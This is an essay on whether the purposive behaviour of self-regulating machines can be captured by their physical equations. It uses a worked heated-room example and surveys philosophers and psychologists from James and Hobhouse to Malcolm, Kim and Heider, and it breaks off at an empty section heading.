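# Whether the Purposive Behaviour of Machines Can Be Captured by Their Physical Equations

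## One machine, described by equations and by purpose

Teleology is the explanation of a thing or event by the end it serves or tends towards. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in a Latin treatise of 1728 (von Glasersfeld, 1990, *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*), but such explanations are much older. Aristotle held that health is the cause of a man's walking about, since he walks for the sake of his health. In mechanical causation, a system's state and the forces acting on it at one moment determine its next state. Since Galileo and Newton, physics has worked mainly with mechanical causes.

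Self-regulating machines are a harder case. An engineer can write down equations for a thermostat, a steam-engine governor or a homing torpedo, and can also say what the device is trying to do. Both descriptions seem true of the same machine. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers have argued for about a century over whether the equations already contain the description of purpose.

### A room with a proportional heater

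Take a room with an electric heater whose power rises in proportion to how far the room is below a chosen temperature. The room's temperature then obeys one equation:

C dT/dt = −k(T − T_out) + G(r − T)

The left side is the rate at which the room gains heat. On the right, the first term is the heat that leaks out through the walls and the second is the heat that the heater supplies. The symbols are these:

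- T is the temperature of the room, and dT/dt is how fast it changes.
- T_out is the temperature outside.
- C is the heat capacity of the room, here 1 kilowatt-hour per kelvin (a kelvin is a step of one degree Celsius), so that one kilowatt of surplus heat warms the room by one degree in an hour.
- k measures how leaky the walls are. At 0.1 kilowatts per kelvin, the room loses 100 watts for each degree by which it is warmer than the air outside.
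- r is the setting on the heater's dial, here 20 °C. Control engineers call it the reference value.
- G is the strength of the heater's response, 1.9 kilowatts for each degree by which the room falls short of the setting.

T is the state variable. Anyone who knows its present value, and knows what will happen to the things that act on the room from outside, can work out how the room goes on, without knowing its past. Those outside things are the inputs, T_out and r. The weather changes one and the occupant changes the other. C, k and G are parameters, quantities that stay fixed while the machine runs and that depend on how someone built the room and the heater. (The line between an input and a parameter is partly a matter of convenience. A dial that nobody touches all winter might as well be a parameter.)

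The heater's term is standard. The University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*, a teaching page about ovens, gives the same law and calls it proportional control. It adds that nearly all domestic thermostats use a cruder method, switching between full power and none, but the proportional heater makes the arithmetic easier. A heater cannot remove heat and has a maximum power, so the equation holds only while the room is below the setting and the heater is below its maximum.

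Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the weather holds. The room warms or cools until the heat coming in equals the heat going out, and after that its temperature no longer changes. This is the steady state. Putting dT/dt = 0 and solving for T gives

T = (k T_out + G r) / (k + G)

which comes to 38 divided by 2, or 19 °C. The room is then one degree short of the setting, so the heater supplies 1.9 kW, and the walls lose 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 kW.

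Now the temperature outside drops to −10 °C. At first the heater's power is unchanged, because the room is still at 19 °C, but the walls now lose 2.9 kW, so the room begins to cool at one degree an hour. As it cools, the shortfall grows, and the heater's power grows with it. After an hour the room is at about 18.6 °C. It settles at 18.5 °C, where the heater supplies the 2.85 kW that the walls lose.

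Suppose the heater's power stays fixed at 1.9 kW during the same cold spell. The room still starts to cool at one degree an hour, but only the shrinking difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures slows the fall. The room is close to 10 °C after a day and eventually settles at 9 °C, because the steady temperature now equals the outside temperature plus the heater's power divided by k. Lecture notes for Stanford University's *Feedback control systems* course use the same relation for an electrically heated plate. A ten-degree drop outside therefore lowers the room temperature by half a degree when the heater responds and by ten degrees when it does not.

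The difference comes from feedback. The room's temperature affects the heater's power, which in turn affects the room's temperature, forming a closed loop. The feedback is negative because a deviation produces an effect that reduces it. Freezing the heater's power cuts the loop. The cold air outside is a disturbance, an influence that would move the room's temperature if nothing opposed it. Engineers call this kind of device a regulator. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter from a control textbook, defines regulators as systems designed to hold an output steady against unknown disturbances.

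The room never reaches 20 °C. As the University of Exeter page explains, some shortfall must remain because a proportional heater would supply no power without one. Engineers remove the shortfall by adding a term that accumulates past error and keeps changing the power until the average error is zero. Such a heater would hold the room at 20 °C in either weather, but it would have a second state variable and a smaller margin of stability.

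### The same evening, described by its purpose

Someone in the room might say that the heater "heats more because it is colder out, so as to keep the room warm." This is a good account of what happened that evening, and it doesn't mention C, k or G.

One half of the sentence, "because it is colder out", names an earlier cause but skips a step. The heater has no thermometer outdoors, so the cold affects it only by slightly cooling the room. Gary Cziko makes the same observation about a car's cruise control in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*. The device senses only the car's speed and cannot detect a hill, a headwind or a heavy trailer, yet it holds that speed fairly well.

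The phrase "so as to keep the room warm" is the teleological half. Von Glasersfeld quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that "why?" can ask either for the purpose an event served or for the earlier circumstances that caused it, and that only the latter question has led to scientific knowledge. That verdict reflects an old suspicion that teleological explanations depend on the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization", which the philosopher Ernest Nagel counted as a superstition. The suspicion would be fair if the room's warmth an hour from now had to cause the heater to turn up now.

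This machine involves no backward causation. The setting exists now, as the position of a dial, and the heater's power at each moment depends on the setting and the room's temperature at that moment. Cziko draws this conclusion about control systems generally, because they compare a present goal state with a present perception and act on the difference. It is still an open question whether "so as to" describes something in the equation or something the speaker has added to it.

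The speaker has arguably added something, or at least selected something, because the two descriptions support different forecasts. Nobody could get the figure of 2.85 kW from the remark about keeping the room warm. But someone who knows only that the heater is meant to keep the room warm can guess what will happen if a child leaves a window open. For this room, when it is 0 °C outside, a window that doubles k lowers the temperature to 18.1 °C and raises the heater's power to 3.62 kW. The same person can make the same guess about a gas boiler or a coal stove with an automatic damper, whose equations are quite different. The purposive description is less detailed but applies to more devices. A defender of the equations can reply that each of these devices has equations too, and that the guess about the window follows from each set.

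### Three questions

Arguments on this subject often run together three questions that can have different answers.

1. Can one predict everything the machine does from its equations?
2. Do the equations show that the machine is goal-directed?
3. Do they show which goal it has?

There is a strong case that the equations suffice for prediction. Given the starting temperature, the weather and the setting, the equation gives the temperature and the heater's power at every later moment. A real heater would need more equations of the same sort, to account for the heat stored in its element and the limit on its power. None of them would include a term for purpose, and leaving it out would not make the forecasts less accurate.

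It is much less clear whether the equations show goal-directedness. The leak through the walls can be rewritten as k(T_out − T), which has the same form as the heater's term, G(r − T). Mathematically, the heater draws the room towards 20 °C just as the walls draw it towards the temperature outside, yet people do not usually say that walls aim to make rooms cold. Suppose the heater were replaced by an enormous tank of water at 20 °C, connected to the room through a metal plate that passes 1.9 kW for each degree of difference. The room would obey the same equation, with the same numbers. It would settle at 19 °C as before, and at 18.5 °C in the cold spell, when the flow of heat from the tank would rise from 1.9 to 2.85 kW. Someone who calls the heater goal-directed because of its equation must say the same of the tank, or point to some further fact about the heater, perhaps that it has a sensor,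 a separate energy supply or a dial. Those facts are physical too, and a fuller set of equations might cover them, but the single equation for T does not.

If the heater does have a goal, the obvious candidate in the equation is r, or 20 °C. But the room settles at 19 °C or 18.5 °C, never at 20 °C, so the temperature the machine reaches may differ from its goal. The goal also may not concern the room. If a reading lamp is beside the sensor, the heater will keep the sensor warm while the rest of the room goes cold. The equation doesn't show this difference because it uses T for both the heat on the sensor, which is proximal (at the machine's own boundary), and the warmth of the room, which is distal (further away).

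Von Glasersfeld says that users always set the goals of artificial devices, from refrigerator thermostats to target-finding projectiles. Cziko contrasts cruise control, which has buttons for changing its reference value, with a human driver, who has none and may speed up when asked to slow down. On these grounds, someone could accept that the heater is directed at a definite temperature and still deny that the purpose belongs to the heater.

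One can therefore consistently hold that the equations predict everything a machine does but show nothing about its goals. One can also consistently hold that they show the machine is goal-directed, but not whether its goal concerns the sensor or the room.

### Mechanists, defenders of purpose and the new machines

Watt's governor had been holding steam engines at a steady speed for more than a century before a dispute about the behaviour of animals and people made the question of purpose in machines urgent. In the first decades of the twentieth century, mechanists wanted to explain all behaviour by the kinds of cause that physics already recognised. Ivan Pavlov treated behaviour as a set of reflexes, and in 1913 John B. Watson called on psychologists to drop consciousness altogether and study observable behaviour and its causes. In *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, another chapter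 of his book, Cziko describes this behaviourism as an attempt to extend Newton's one-way mechanics of cause and effect to living things. The mechanists' best-known opponent, the psychologist William McDougall (1929), argued that purposive action is a type of event radically different from all mechanistic events.

*The Epistemic Roles of Automata from Cybernetics to Contemporary Robotics* (Datteri, 2019) describes a small wheeled vehicle with two light sensors at the front, which the engineers John Hammond Jr. and Benjamin Miessner built around 1915. When light fell on one sensor, an electrical mechanism steered the vehicle towards that side, so it moved towards a lamp. The physiologist Jacques Loeb's mechanistic theory of how moths fly to light had inspired the design, and Loeb saw the vehicle as support for his theory.

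McDougall also held that nobody could build a machine that changed its behaviour through memory. Cordeschi (1991), in *The Discovery of the Artificial*, treats the devices of the psychologist Clark Hull as the mechanists' answer. In 1929 Hull and the chemist H. D. Baernstein published a preview of an electrical circuit that imitated Pavlov's conditioned reflex. One button lit a lamp from the start, as food makes a dog salivate. A second button, standing for the bell, at first did nothing. But if the experimenter pressed the second button for a couple of seconds and then the first, the current warmed tubes of toluene. The toluene expanded and pushed up a column of mercury, which closed a new connection. For a time afterwards, the second button lit the lamp by itself. In 1930 Hull argued that persistent effort by varied means, which people called "purposive" to distinguish it from the behaviour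 of "ordinary automatic machines", followed from the same simple principles of association. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published their definition of purpose by negative feedback thirteen years later.

Both sides could interpret either device as support for their view, so neither device settled the dispute. If a vehicle with two sensors and a steering motor seeks the light, then perhaps seeking is nothing more than mechanism. Alternatively, perhaps the vehicle does not seek anything, and moving towards a lamp was never good evidence of a purpose. Defenders of purpose who took the second view had to explain what acting for an end involves that the vehicle lacked.

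## How acting for an end was said to differ from mechanical causation

Some 25 years before Hammond and Miessner built their vehicle, William James wrote in his *Principles of Psychology* (1890) that a creature with a purpose is distinguished by changing its means when something blocks its way. Later writers added that an end lies in the future and so cannot be a mechanical cause, that purposive behaviour follows laws of a different form, and that a complete mechanical explanation rules out a purposive one. The heated room is a useful test for all these arguments because its equation is known.

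### Varying means and a fixed end

James took the pursuit of a fixed end by varying means as the mark of a mind. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* quotes at length the contrast he drew between this and mechanical motion. Iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if someone lays a card over it, they stick to the card and stay there, although a short way round its edge would bring them to the metal. Romeo is drawn to Juliet as the filings are to the magnet, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. James also compared air bubbles with a frog, both rising through a pail of water until an upturned jar full of water stops them. The bubbles stay under the glass, while the frog swims back down, finds the rim and comes up outside.

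The argument has two premises. The first is that some things show means-end control, meaning that they reach the same end by different means when circumstances change. The second is that nothing merely mechanical does this.

Experiments support the first premise. D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, taught rats to swim through a maze to reach food. He then put in a raised floor so the rats had to wade. Wading involves different movements and sensations, so rats that had learned only a chain of swimming movements would have had to learn the maze again. After a single run, Macfarlane's rats did as well as they had before.

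The second premise is weaker. The psychologist Fritz Heider, in *Environmental Determinants in Psychological Theories*, quotes the behaviourist A. P. Weiss, who compared purposive behaviour to rain because virtually every drop eventually reaches the ocean, by a route that depends on where it falls. A follower of James can reply that a drop in a hollow stays there, because it never runs uphill. The raindrop makes no detours, whereas the frog had to go down before it could come up, and Romeo may have to walk away from Juliet to reach the end of the wall.

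The heater doesn't make detours either. It varies its means only by changing how much heat it supplies, as it does in the cold spell. If someone unplugs it, it has no other way to warm the room. But some machines do make detours. When the flame of a gas boiler goes out, its controls typically shut the gas valve, run a fan to clear the chamber and only then try to relight the burner. The room loses heat in the meantime. An engineer designed that sequence, and ordinary circuits carry it out. The difference in behaviour that James described is real, but it doesn't separate mechanical things from non-mechanical ones.

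Heider, who was interested in proximal and distal determinants, quotes a passage from *Mind in Evolution* by the sociologist and philosopher L. T. Hobhouse. In it, a philosopher from another planet, who knows nothing of life on earth, watches a stone rolling downhill and a man running to catch his train. An obstacle stops the stone, but the man goes round it. After comparing many such cases, the visitor would conclude that there are two kinds of correlation. The stone's motion depends on its own properties and the forces acting on it, whatever the outcome, while the man's steps mostly depend, from moment to moment, on how they bear on a later result.

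Hobhouse then conceded that the visitor might discover a mechanism behind the second kind of correlation. If so, a mechanical arrangement would make the relation to the result operative, "But operative it still would be", and the two kinds of correlation would remain distinct even if both were mechanical underneath. In *Development and Purpose* (1913), he accepted that when someone sees a ball coming and catches it, a continuous physiological process leads from his eye to his muscles. He left open whether the real explanation must always come from the bodily side.

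This concession makes the argument more modest and much easier to defend. In the example of the heated room, a working heater and a heater stuck at 1.9 kW both hold the room at 19 °C when it is 0 °C outside, so someone who looked in only on that evening could not tell them apart. But the room's temperature affects only the working heater's power, as becomes obvious in the cold spell.

The tank of water at 20 °C is a problem for this reading because the flow of heat from it also depends on the temperature of the room, which puts the tank in the same class as the running man rather than the stone. Hobhouse's distinction still holds, but as a distinction between physical arrangements. Excluding the tank from the running man's class would require a further condition.

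### An end that has not happened yet

A cause comes before its effect, but the end an action aims at comes after the action, so if the end explains the action, it cannot do so as an ordinary cause. Defenders of purpose can use this to argue that purposive action lies outside mechanics, and mechanists can use it to argue that talk of ends is confused.

One reply follows from the heater example, since the dial exists and affects the heater in the present. Von Glasersfeld, in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, gives a similar reply for people. Someone who reaches behind the washbasin for the toothpaste, or searches for misplaced car keys, has a clear goal, but past experience guides them. The philosopher Donald Davidson made the reply more precise. In his account, a person acts because they have a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believe that this action is of that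 kind. The attitude and the belief together cause the action, and both exist when the person acts. The account also covers actions that fail. If the man misses his train, no future event of catching it could have drawn him along the platform, but he still wanted to catch it.

Perry (1917), in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, examined the view that purpose consists in determination by the future. He pointed out that one can also derive this view from the time relations of an ordinary causal system, if one thinks of causation as a logical relation and not as impact. The equation for the room can be solved backward as well as forward in time. Given the weather and the setting, a temperature of about 18.57 °C one hour into the cold spell implies that the room was at 19 °C when the spell began. In this sense the later state determines the earlier one. But the same holds for the stone on the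 hill, if one knows its equations, so determination of this sort cannot distinguish purpose from mechanical causation.

The reply that something present does the causing is therefore the better one, but it has a cost. It confines purpose to systems in which something represents the end. Take an idealised heater with no dial and no separate sensor, made of a ceramic whose electrical resistance rises as it warms. Suppose its power in kilowatts is

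P = 38 − 1.9T

where T is again the temperature of the room. (No real ceramic is likely to respond so steeply.) This is the same as 1.9(20 − T), so the room behaves exactly as it did before. Yet nothing in the device is set to 20 °C, which is merely the temperature at which its power would fall to zero.

Someone who thinks that acting for an end requires a representation of it can say that this heater has no end, although it does everything for the room that the other heater did. Or they can say that the properties of the ceramic represent 20 °C, but then the temperature of the water in the tank presumably represents it too, and the requirement no longer excludes much.

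Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, avoids the choice by denying that explanations of action must start from inner states. His example is Boris, who returned a jacket because he could not afford it. Davidson and many others would say that the immediate reason was Boris's belief that he could not afford it, a move Stout calls the "internalist shift" and rejects. He argues that the explanation citing the fact itself is more basic. It is still causal, because the action comes from a process that adapts its results to what there is good reason to do. In his view, people can attribute beliefs and intentions to Boris only because they can already recognise such a process in him.

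Stout therefore needs neither backward causation nor an inner representation of the end, but he does need a way to identify the right kind of process. He reserves this form of explanation for processes that work according to practical rationality, which is a much stronger condition than adjusting the heat to the weather. The argument from time does not show that purpose lies outside mechanics, but it leaves a disagreement about whether a system with a purpose has to represent that purpose.

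### Behaviour that occurs because it is required

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguished acting for an end from mechanical causation by the form of the laws involved. An ordinary law says that when a system is in a certain state, some event follows. Taylor described another kind of law, under which a behaviour occurs whenever the state of the system and its surroundings makes that behaviour necessary for the goal. Such a law mentions the goal only to specify which present circumstances call for the behaviour, so the future goal does not have to cause the present behaviour.

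Taylor added that to call a system purposive is to claim that laws of this form hold at the most basic level of explanation. If ordinary laws at a lower level account for a machine's goal-seeking, the machine isn't purposive in his sense.

Without the added condition, Taylor's form of law fits the heater well. Holding the room at 20 °C requires 2 kW when it is 0 °C outside and 3 kW when it is −10 °C. The heater settles at 1.9 kW and 2.85 kW, which is 95% of the requirement each time. In general the requirement is k(r − T_out), and the steady-state formula gives the heater's power as

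P = [G / (k + G)] × k(r − T_out)

The law that "the heater supplies nearly what is required" is true of this room and follows from the equation. Because this law is derived from a mechanical one, the heater does not meet the added condition for acting for an end.

The philosopher Larry Wright, in papers of the early 1970s, accepted that purposive behaviour occurs because the goal requires it, but he denied that this conflicts with mechanism. (He later built an account of function on a similar use of "because".) For Wright the claim is empirical, and an experimenter can test it by changing whether the behaviour is needed, keeping other things the same, and seeing whether the behaviour still occurs. The cold spell amounts to a test of this kind, which the working heater passes and the heater stuck at 1.9 kW fails. Finding a circuit inside the casing would not alter either result, because a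 mechanism may explain why the behaviour depends on the need without making the dependence any less real.

Taylor nevertheless had a reason for his condition, at least where people are concerned. Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, develops it by defining "more basic". In his example, going without food for a certain number of hours always makes people hungry, and so does a chemical condition of the tissues that he calls cell-starvation. The law linking cell-starvation to hunger is more basic if fasting produces hunger only when the cells are starved, while starved cells produce hunger whether or not the person has fasted.

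Malcolm asks whether a principle about purposes could depend on a law about nerves in this way. His example is a man whose hat has blown onto a roof. If the man wants his hat back and believes he must climb a ladder to get it, he will climb, provided there are no countervailing factors, such as a fear of ladders or a suspicion that somebody will take the ladder away while he is up there. If there were no such factors and he still didn't climb, it would not be true that he wanted the hat. The principle is therefore true because of what "want" means. Taylor had said the same about "intend". Malcolm concludes that no law of nature could be more basic than the principle, since its truth doesn't depend on any law of nature.

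The heater shows what is missing from this argument. If it stayed off while the room was at 15 °C, with the power on, the wiring intact and nothing else wrong, nobody would go on saying that it was set to keep the room at 20 °C. So the heater's purpose and behaviour are also connected in meaning. But it is a contingent fact that this particular heater is set to keep the room at 20 °C, and its wiring explains that fact. Similarly, it may be true by definition that people who want their hats climb ladders when nothing counts against it, while physiology explains how this man came to want his.

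Some philosophers argued that intentions cannot cause actions because the two are connected in meaning. Davidson rejected that argument. Stout disagrees with much of Davidson's theory but thinks he was right to reject it.

For the heater, the mechanical law is more basic even by Malcolm's definition. When a reading lamp warms the sensor, the heater still follows the mechanical law in responding to the sensor's temperature, but it no longer supplies the heat that the room requires. A law of Taylor's form still accurately describes the heater, but this does not show that the description is irreducible. The same form of law also fits the tank, which also supplies 95% of the requirement.

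### Whether a complete mechanism displaces the purpose

Malcolm's main argument is more ambitious. He imagines a finished neurophysiology that can explain and predict every movement of the human body except those that outside forces produce. Its laws say that whenever an organism with a certain structure is in a certain neural state, it makes a certain movement. The theory doesn't mention intentions or desires. Applied to the man on the ladder, the argument runs as follows:

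1. The man's neural states are sufficient for his movements up the ladder.
2. He would therefore have moved in exactly the same way without any intention of getting his hat.
3. If one thing causes another, the second would not have happened without the first.
4. So his intention did not cause his movements, and it is false that he climbed because he wanted his hat.

Malcolm illustrates the point with a man who turns a doorknob just as the door opens. An electric mechanism hidden in the door and unconnected to the knob opened the door, so the man did not open it. If another mechanism turned the knob, he didn't turn the knob either. Malcolm thought a complete neurophysiology would raise the same doubt about whether the man moved his hand.

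Malcolm argued that if the theory is true, nobody has intentions. Asserting something is an intentional act, so nobody could consistently assert that the theory is true. He did not think this showed the theory to be false, and he allowed that science might confirm it. In a postscript he admitted that he had not really proved that a complete neural explanation and a complete purposive one cannot both hold.

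The second step is the doubtful one, and Alvin Goldman disputed it in 1969. He agreed that an intention must be necessary for a movement in order to cause it, leaving aside cases with more than one sufficient cause. But he denied that a sufficient neural state makes the intention unnecessary. Perhaps the man would have had to be in a different neural state to lack the intention. If so, he would not have climbed without it.

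The heater example supports Goldman's view. At 0 °C outside, the state of the circuit is sufficient for a power of 1.9 kW, but the heater would not have supplied 1.9 kW at every setting. With the dial at 19 °C, the circuit would have been in a different state and the power would have settled at about 1.8 kW. The setting is a fact about the circuit, so explaining the power by the setting is compatible with explaining it by the circuit's state.

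Malcolm had anticipated replies that tie the intention to the neural state. One is that the intention is the neural state. He answered that it makes no sense to look for an intention's location in the brain, and that nobody had explained how having an intention and being in a neural state could be one property rather than two that always occur together. Another is that the neural state causes both the movement and the intention. He said one could then imagine people who always did what they intended not to do, which he thought absurd. He also considered the view that having an intention is just a pattern of behaviour. He objected that an intention can be defeated by, for example, a wish not to look ridiculous, so an account of the pattern would have to mention further wants and beliefs.

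These answers may have some force in a debate about the human mind, but they don't help with the heater, because nobody doubts that its setting is a physical arrangement. Malcolm's argument does work where the two supposed causes are unconnected, as with the doorknob. If the power is stuck at 1.9 kW while the dial still reads 20 °C, the setting has no effect and doesn't explain the heat.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim reopened the dispute in 1989 in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion*. The abstract of the Spanish version, Kim (1990), *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, states the principle he defended, that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. The same behaviour can therefore have both a purposive and a mechanical explanation, but they cannot both be complete and independent. Kim argues that if a person's reasons and a neural event both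 seem to cause a muscle to contract, the reasons must owe their causal power to the neural event. Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, notes that Kim at first did not exclude mental causes that depend on sufficient physical causes, but later did.

Kim's earlier position suits the heater. Saying that it heats more "so as to keep the room warm" can be a good explanation, although its truth depends on the circuit. *Mechanism and purpose*, a defence of natural teleology, rejects Kim's principle. It holds that a mechanical explanation relies on a constant relation between mechanism and effect, and a teleological one on a constant relation between goal and means. It considers each complete and holds that replacing either with the other would leave something unexplained.

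The example of the heated room supports part of this. If the owner switched to a gas boiler, the purposive description would still fit, but the old heater's circuit diagram would not. In each case, though, the relation between goal and means holds because of the mechanism in use, and it fails if the mechanism sticks. The two explanations give different information, but they are not independent in Kim's sense.

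Another response to Malcolm questions the theory he imagined. Charles Taylor returned to the subject in *How is mechanism conceivable?*, which asks whether a neurophysiological account of human behaviour must be a mechanist one. If a finished science of the brain needed purposive concepts, it would not displace purposes. This possibility matters for people, but engineers can already explain the heater without such concepts.

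Why, then, should anyone keep the purposive explanation of the heater? In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett asks more generally why we should not always prefer chemical explanations, since they rest on wider and deeper principles and can in theory be more precise. His answer relies on what he calls the unity thesis, which is roughly that a purposive explanation is justified when it unites pieces of behaviour that no single mechanism unites. He finds support for this in the way people say "Oh, so that's all it was!" when a simple mechanism turns out to lie behind apparently intelligent behaviour.

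By this standard, the case for ascribing a purpose to the heater is weak, because one short equation covers everything it does. The case is much stronger for a family that keeps warm by closing the windows, lighting a fire and fetching blankets. Each of those acts presumably has a physiological explanation, but their obvious common feature is their end. Romeo's behaviour is similar, since climbing a wall and walking round it involve quite different movements.

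## Proximal and distal determination

The family's different ways of keeping warm share a distal result, the warmth of the house, but the limb movements, which are proximal, differ each time. A distal determinant can be distant in time as well as space. In 1939 Heider argued that schools of psychology differed largely in whether they looked for laws in proximal or distal terms.

### What the river is doing

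Heider started from the psychologist Edwin Holt's remark that a river flows towards the next lower level of the ground, not towards the sea. Holt asked what one could remove without changing the river's course. Most of the river would run as before if the sea dried up, but not if somebody levelled the hills. By the same test, a man Holt sees passing his window is walking to the theatre rather than past the window, because moving the theatre would change his path and bricking up the window would not.

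Heider concluded from this that, of the infinitely many true ways to describe where something is going, only a few are relevant, meaning that they make a simple description possible. He also concluded that a relevant determinant can be recognised by a constant function, a relation between the behaviour and the determinant that stays the same from one situation to the next.

He also gave a more abstract example, to which coordinates are added here. A particle A moves in a straight line from (0, 0) towards a point M at (10, 0). It is also moving directly away from a point N at (−10, 0), and towards the vertical line through M, at right angles to it. All three descriptions are true. To choose between them, the experimenter moves the particle to (0, 5) and lets it go.

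- If it heads to the right and about 27 degrees downward, it is moving towards M.
- If it heads to the right and about 27 degrees upward, it is moving away from N.
- If it heads straight to the right, it is moving towards the line.

In the first case the old and new paths cross at M, which identifies the place but not the feature of it that matters. If there is a hot lamp at M, the experimenter still has to find out whether the particle responds to the light or the heat.

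The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka, whom Heider quotes, complicated the test with the example of a rat that runs towards the place where its food was, although the experimenter has just taken the food away. The rat keeps running as before until it is close enough to notice the removal. Holt's theatregoer would likewise set out for a theatre that had burned down an hour earlier. "Towards the food" may therefore be the best simple description of a hundred runs but still fail Holt's test on this one.

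Sometimes two sets of determinants both seem to qualify. Heider compared this to a book whose letters make sense when read as either English or German. He thought that psychologists often relied on general preferences, as well as evidence, to decide which set to treat as basic. One such preference, a reluctance to accept that anything distant in space or time could determine a change, favours proximal determinants, whereas he thought observation favours distal ones.

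### One lever, many movements

Heider had worked on perception since his 1920 dissertation. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, describe the dissertation's central distinction, between things and the media that carry their effects to a perceiver. For example, a ticking watch shakes the air, which moves the eardrum. Someone looking at a house says he sees a house, although sunlight is what reaches his eye. The pattern of light changes with the hour and his position, but he still sees the same house.

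Action has the same structure in the other direction. Heider used B. F. Skinner's 1935 account of a rat pressing a lever as an example. Skinner conceded that a rat can press the lever by an indefinite and very large number of distinguishable acts. Yet the rate of pressing stays steady or changes lawfully. To show that a property of the response doesn't matter, Skinner checked whether responses with the property and responses without it contribute equally to the total. This is much like displacing the particle, since the experimenter changes something and sees whether the function stays constant. If it makes no difference which paw the rat uses, the response can be described by the movement of the lever, without mentioning the paw.

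The same behaviour can therefore be orderly in distal terms and disorderly in proximal ones. The heated room can show this on a small scale. Suppose it also has a gas fire that gives 1 kW when somebody lights it. With the fire lit and 0 °C outside, the room settles at 19.5 °C and the electric heater supplies 0.95 kW, against 18.5 °C and 2.85 kW in the cold spell without the fire. Someone who reads only the electricity meter sees the power vary threefold, while someone who reads only the thermometer sees a change of one degree. (The heater is still a much easier case than the rat, because its power follows a simple law once one knows the temperature of its sensor. Nobody had such a law for the rat's muscles.)

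Heider did not dispute Skinner's results, but he objected that Skinner offered a theory of stimuli and responses, terms that should refer to events at the sense organs and muscles, and then defined the response by what happened to a lever. Heider called this a disguised focus, in which a theorist states a theory in one set of terms but relies on another to make it work. Wolfgang Köhler had pointed out a similar slip in neurologists who spoke of "the retinal stimulus" of an object, as though the retina contained a separate unit for each thing in view.

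Skinner changes terms fairly openly, and he has a reasonable defence. The movement of a lever is as physical as the contraction of a muscle, and an experimenter need not start at the skin. The complaint still counts against anyone who claims to have built up behaviour out of reflexes, because Skinner did not build the class "pressing the lever" that way.

Clark Hull, whose electrical circuit imitated the conditioned reflex, made a more ambitious attempt. A rat that knows several routes to food can swap one for another. Hull called such a set of interchangeable routes a habit-family hierarchy, and he wanted a purely physical mechanism to link them. He proposed the "fractional anticipatory goal reaction", a small part of the final response, such as a trace of chewing, that the rat already makes on its way to the food. This reaction can link the routes if every route arouses it.

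Heider asked what makes the reaction the same on different routes. Suppose one food box is north of the starting point and another is east of it. The reaction has to link the northern routes with one another but not with the eastern ones. It could do this only if it differed with the position of the food, but rats presumably chew the same way in both boxes. The northern reactions differ from the eastern ones in that they belong to eating at the northern box, which is a distal fact.

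A follower of Hull who looked for the difference in the sights and smells near each box would have to explain why stimuli that vary with the light and the angle of approach count as the same box. Tolman made this objection to Skinner and to another behaviourist, Edwin Guthrie. He argued that although they admitted that stimuli and responses vary from one occasion to the next, they had not explained in their own terms why a varied response still counts as the same one.

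### Selection and the field

Anyone who treats proximal laws as basic has to explain why distal laws work as well as they do. To explain this, the proximal theories Heider examined relied almost entirely on selection, in a four-step argument.

1. There are a great many processes or objects, all of which obey causal laws.
2. By chance, a few of them also fit a description in terms of ends.
3. Something eliminates those that don't.
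4. The elimination itself obeys the same causal laws.

Darwin's natural selection has this form. Ordinary causes produce variations, and the few that are useful to the organism last. In psychology, the law of effect describes the same selection among bonds between stimuli and responses, in which responses with satisfying results grow stronger.

If a factory wires heaters at random, some will give more heat as a room cools and others will give less. In a hard winter, rooms with the second kind freeze, the pipes burst and the water ruins the heaters. After a few winters, almost all the heaters still working keep their rooms warm, and this explanation of why they do involves no purpose. If a landlord had thrown out the bad heaters instead, the explanation would include his purpose.

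Heider lists the standard replies from defenders of ends. One is that chance should produce mostly useless things, but observers find few. This reply is weak, because selection may have removed the useless things before anyone looked. Another is that useful things are too complex to have arisen by chance. Darwinians answer that selection works in small steps, none of which needs much luck.

The most serious reply is that useful behaviour appears where no selection has taken place. Macfarlane's rats mastered wading after a single run, so reward had almost no opportunity to select the wading movements. Defenders of selection answer by extrapolation, saying that selection has worked on similar items so often that new ones conform as well. But wading is similar to swimming mainly because it takes the rat along the same route, which is a distal similarity. Unless someone can explain in proximal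 terms why success at swimming should carry over to wading, this answer reintroduces the disguised focus.

Heider thought that derivations by selection in psychology generally succeeded by including distal terms in their assumptions. This objection is much weaker against natural selection itself, because survival and reproduction are physical events whether or not anyone describes them as ends.

Gestalt psychologists borrowed another method from physics, the use of fields. Heider agreed with much of Weiss's comparison between purposive behaviour and a raindrop on its way to the sea, but he thought Weiss had underestimated the role of the gravitational field. A field has a force at every point. If all the forces point towards one place, the same field determines both the local push and the eventual destination.

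The heated room has a simple field of this kind. At 0 °C outside, its equation reduces to

dT/dt = 2(19 − T)

in degrees per hour. At 17 °C the room warms by four degrees an hour, at 18 °C by two, and at 19.5 °C it cools by one. Each rate depends only on present conditions, but together they fix where the room will end up.

Koffka explained eye movements in a similar way. When a bright spot falls outside the centre of the retina, the eye turns until the spot reaches the centre, where the system is in balance. Koffka could describe this in terms of the retina and its stimulation, but the eye usually ends up pointing at an object.

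Heider preferred this method because it doesn't treat either description as spurious, but it doesn't explain why a field's forces lead where they do. Gravity pulls water downhill everywhere, and only the lie of the land determines whether downhill leads to the sea. Rain that falls in the Okavango's basin, for example, doesn't reach the sea, because the river ends in an inland delta in Botswana. Holt's objection to the river therefore applies to the raindrop too. Likewise, we need to explain why the forces in an organism's field lead to food or to visible objects rather than somewhere else. Heider made a related criticism, that Gestalt psychologists had no account of how experience improves an organism's fit with its surroundings. Selection theories are at least attempts to explain that. Some later writers nevertheless used fields to define goal-directedness itself.

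### A lamp beside the sensor

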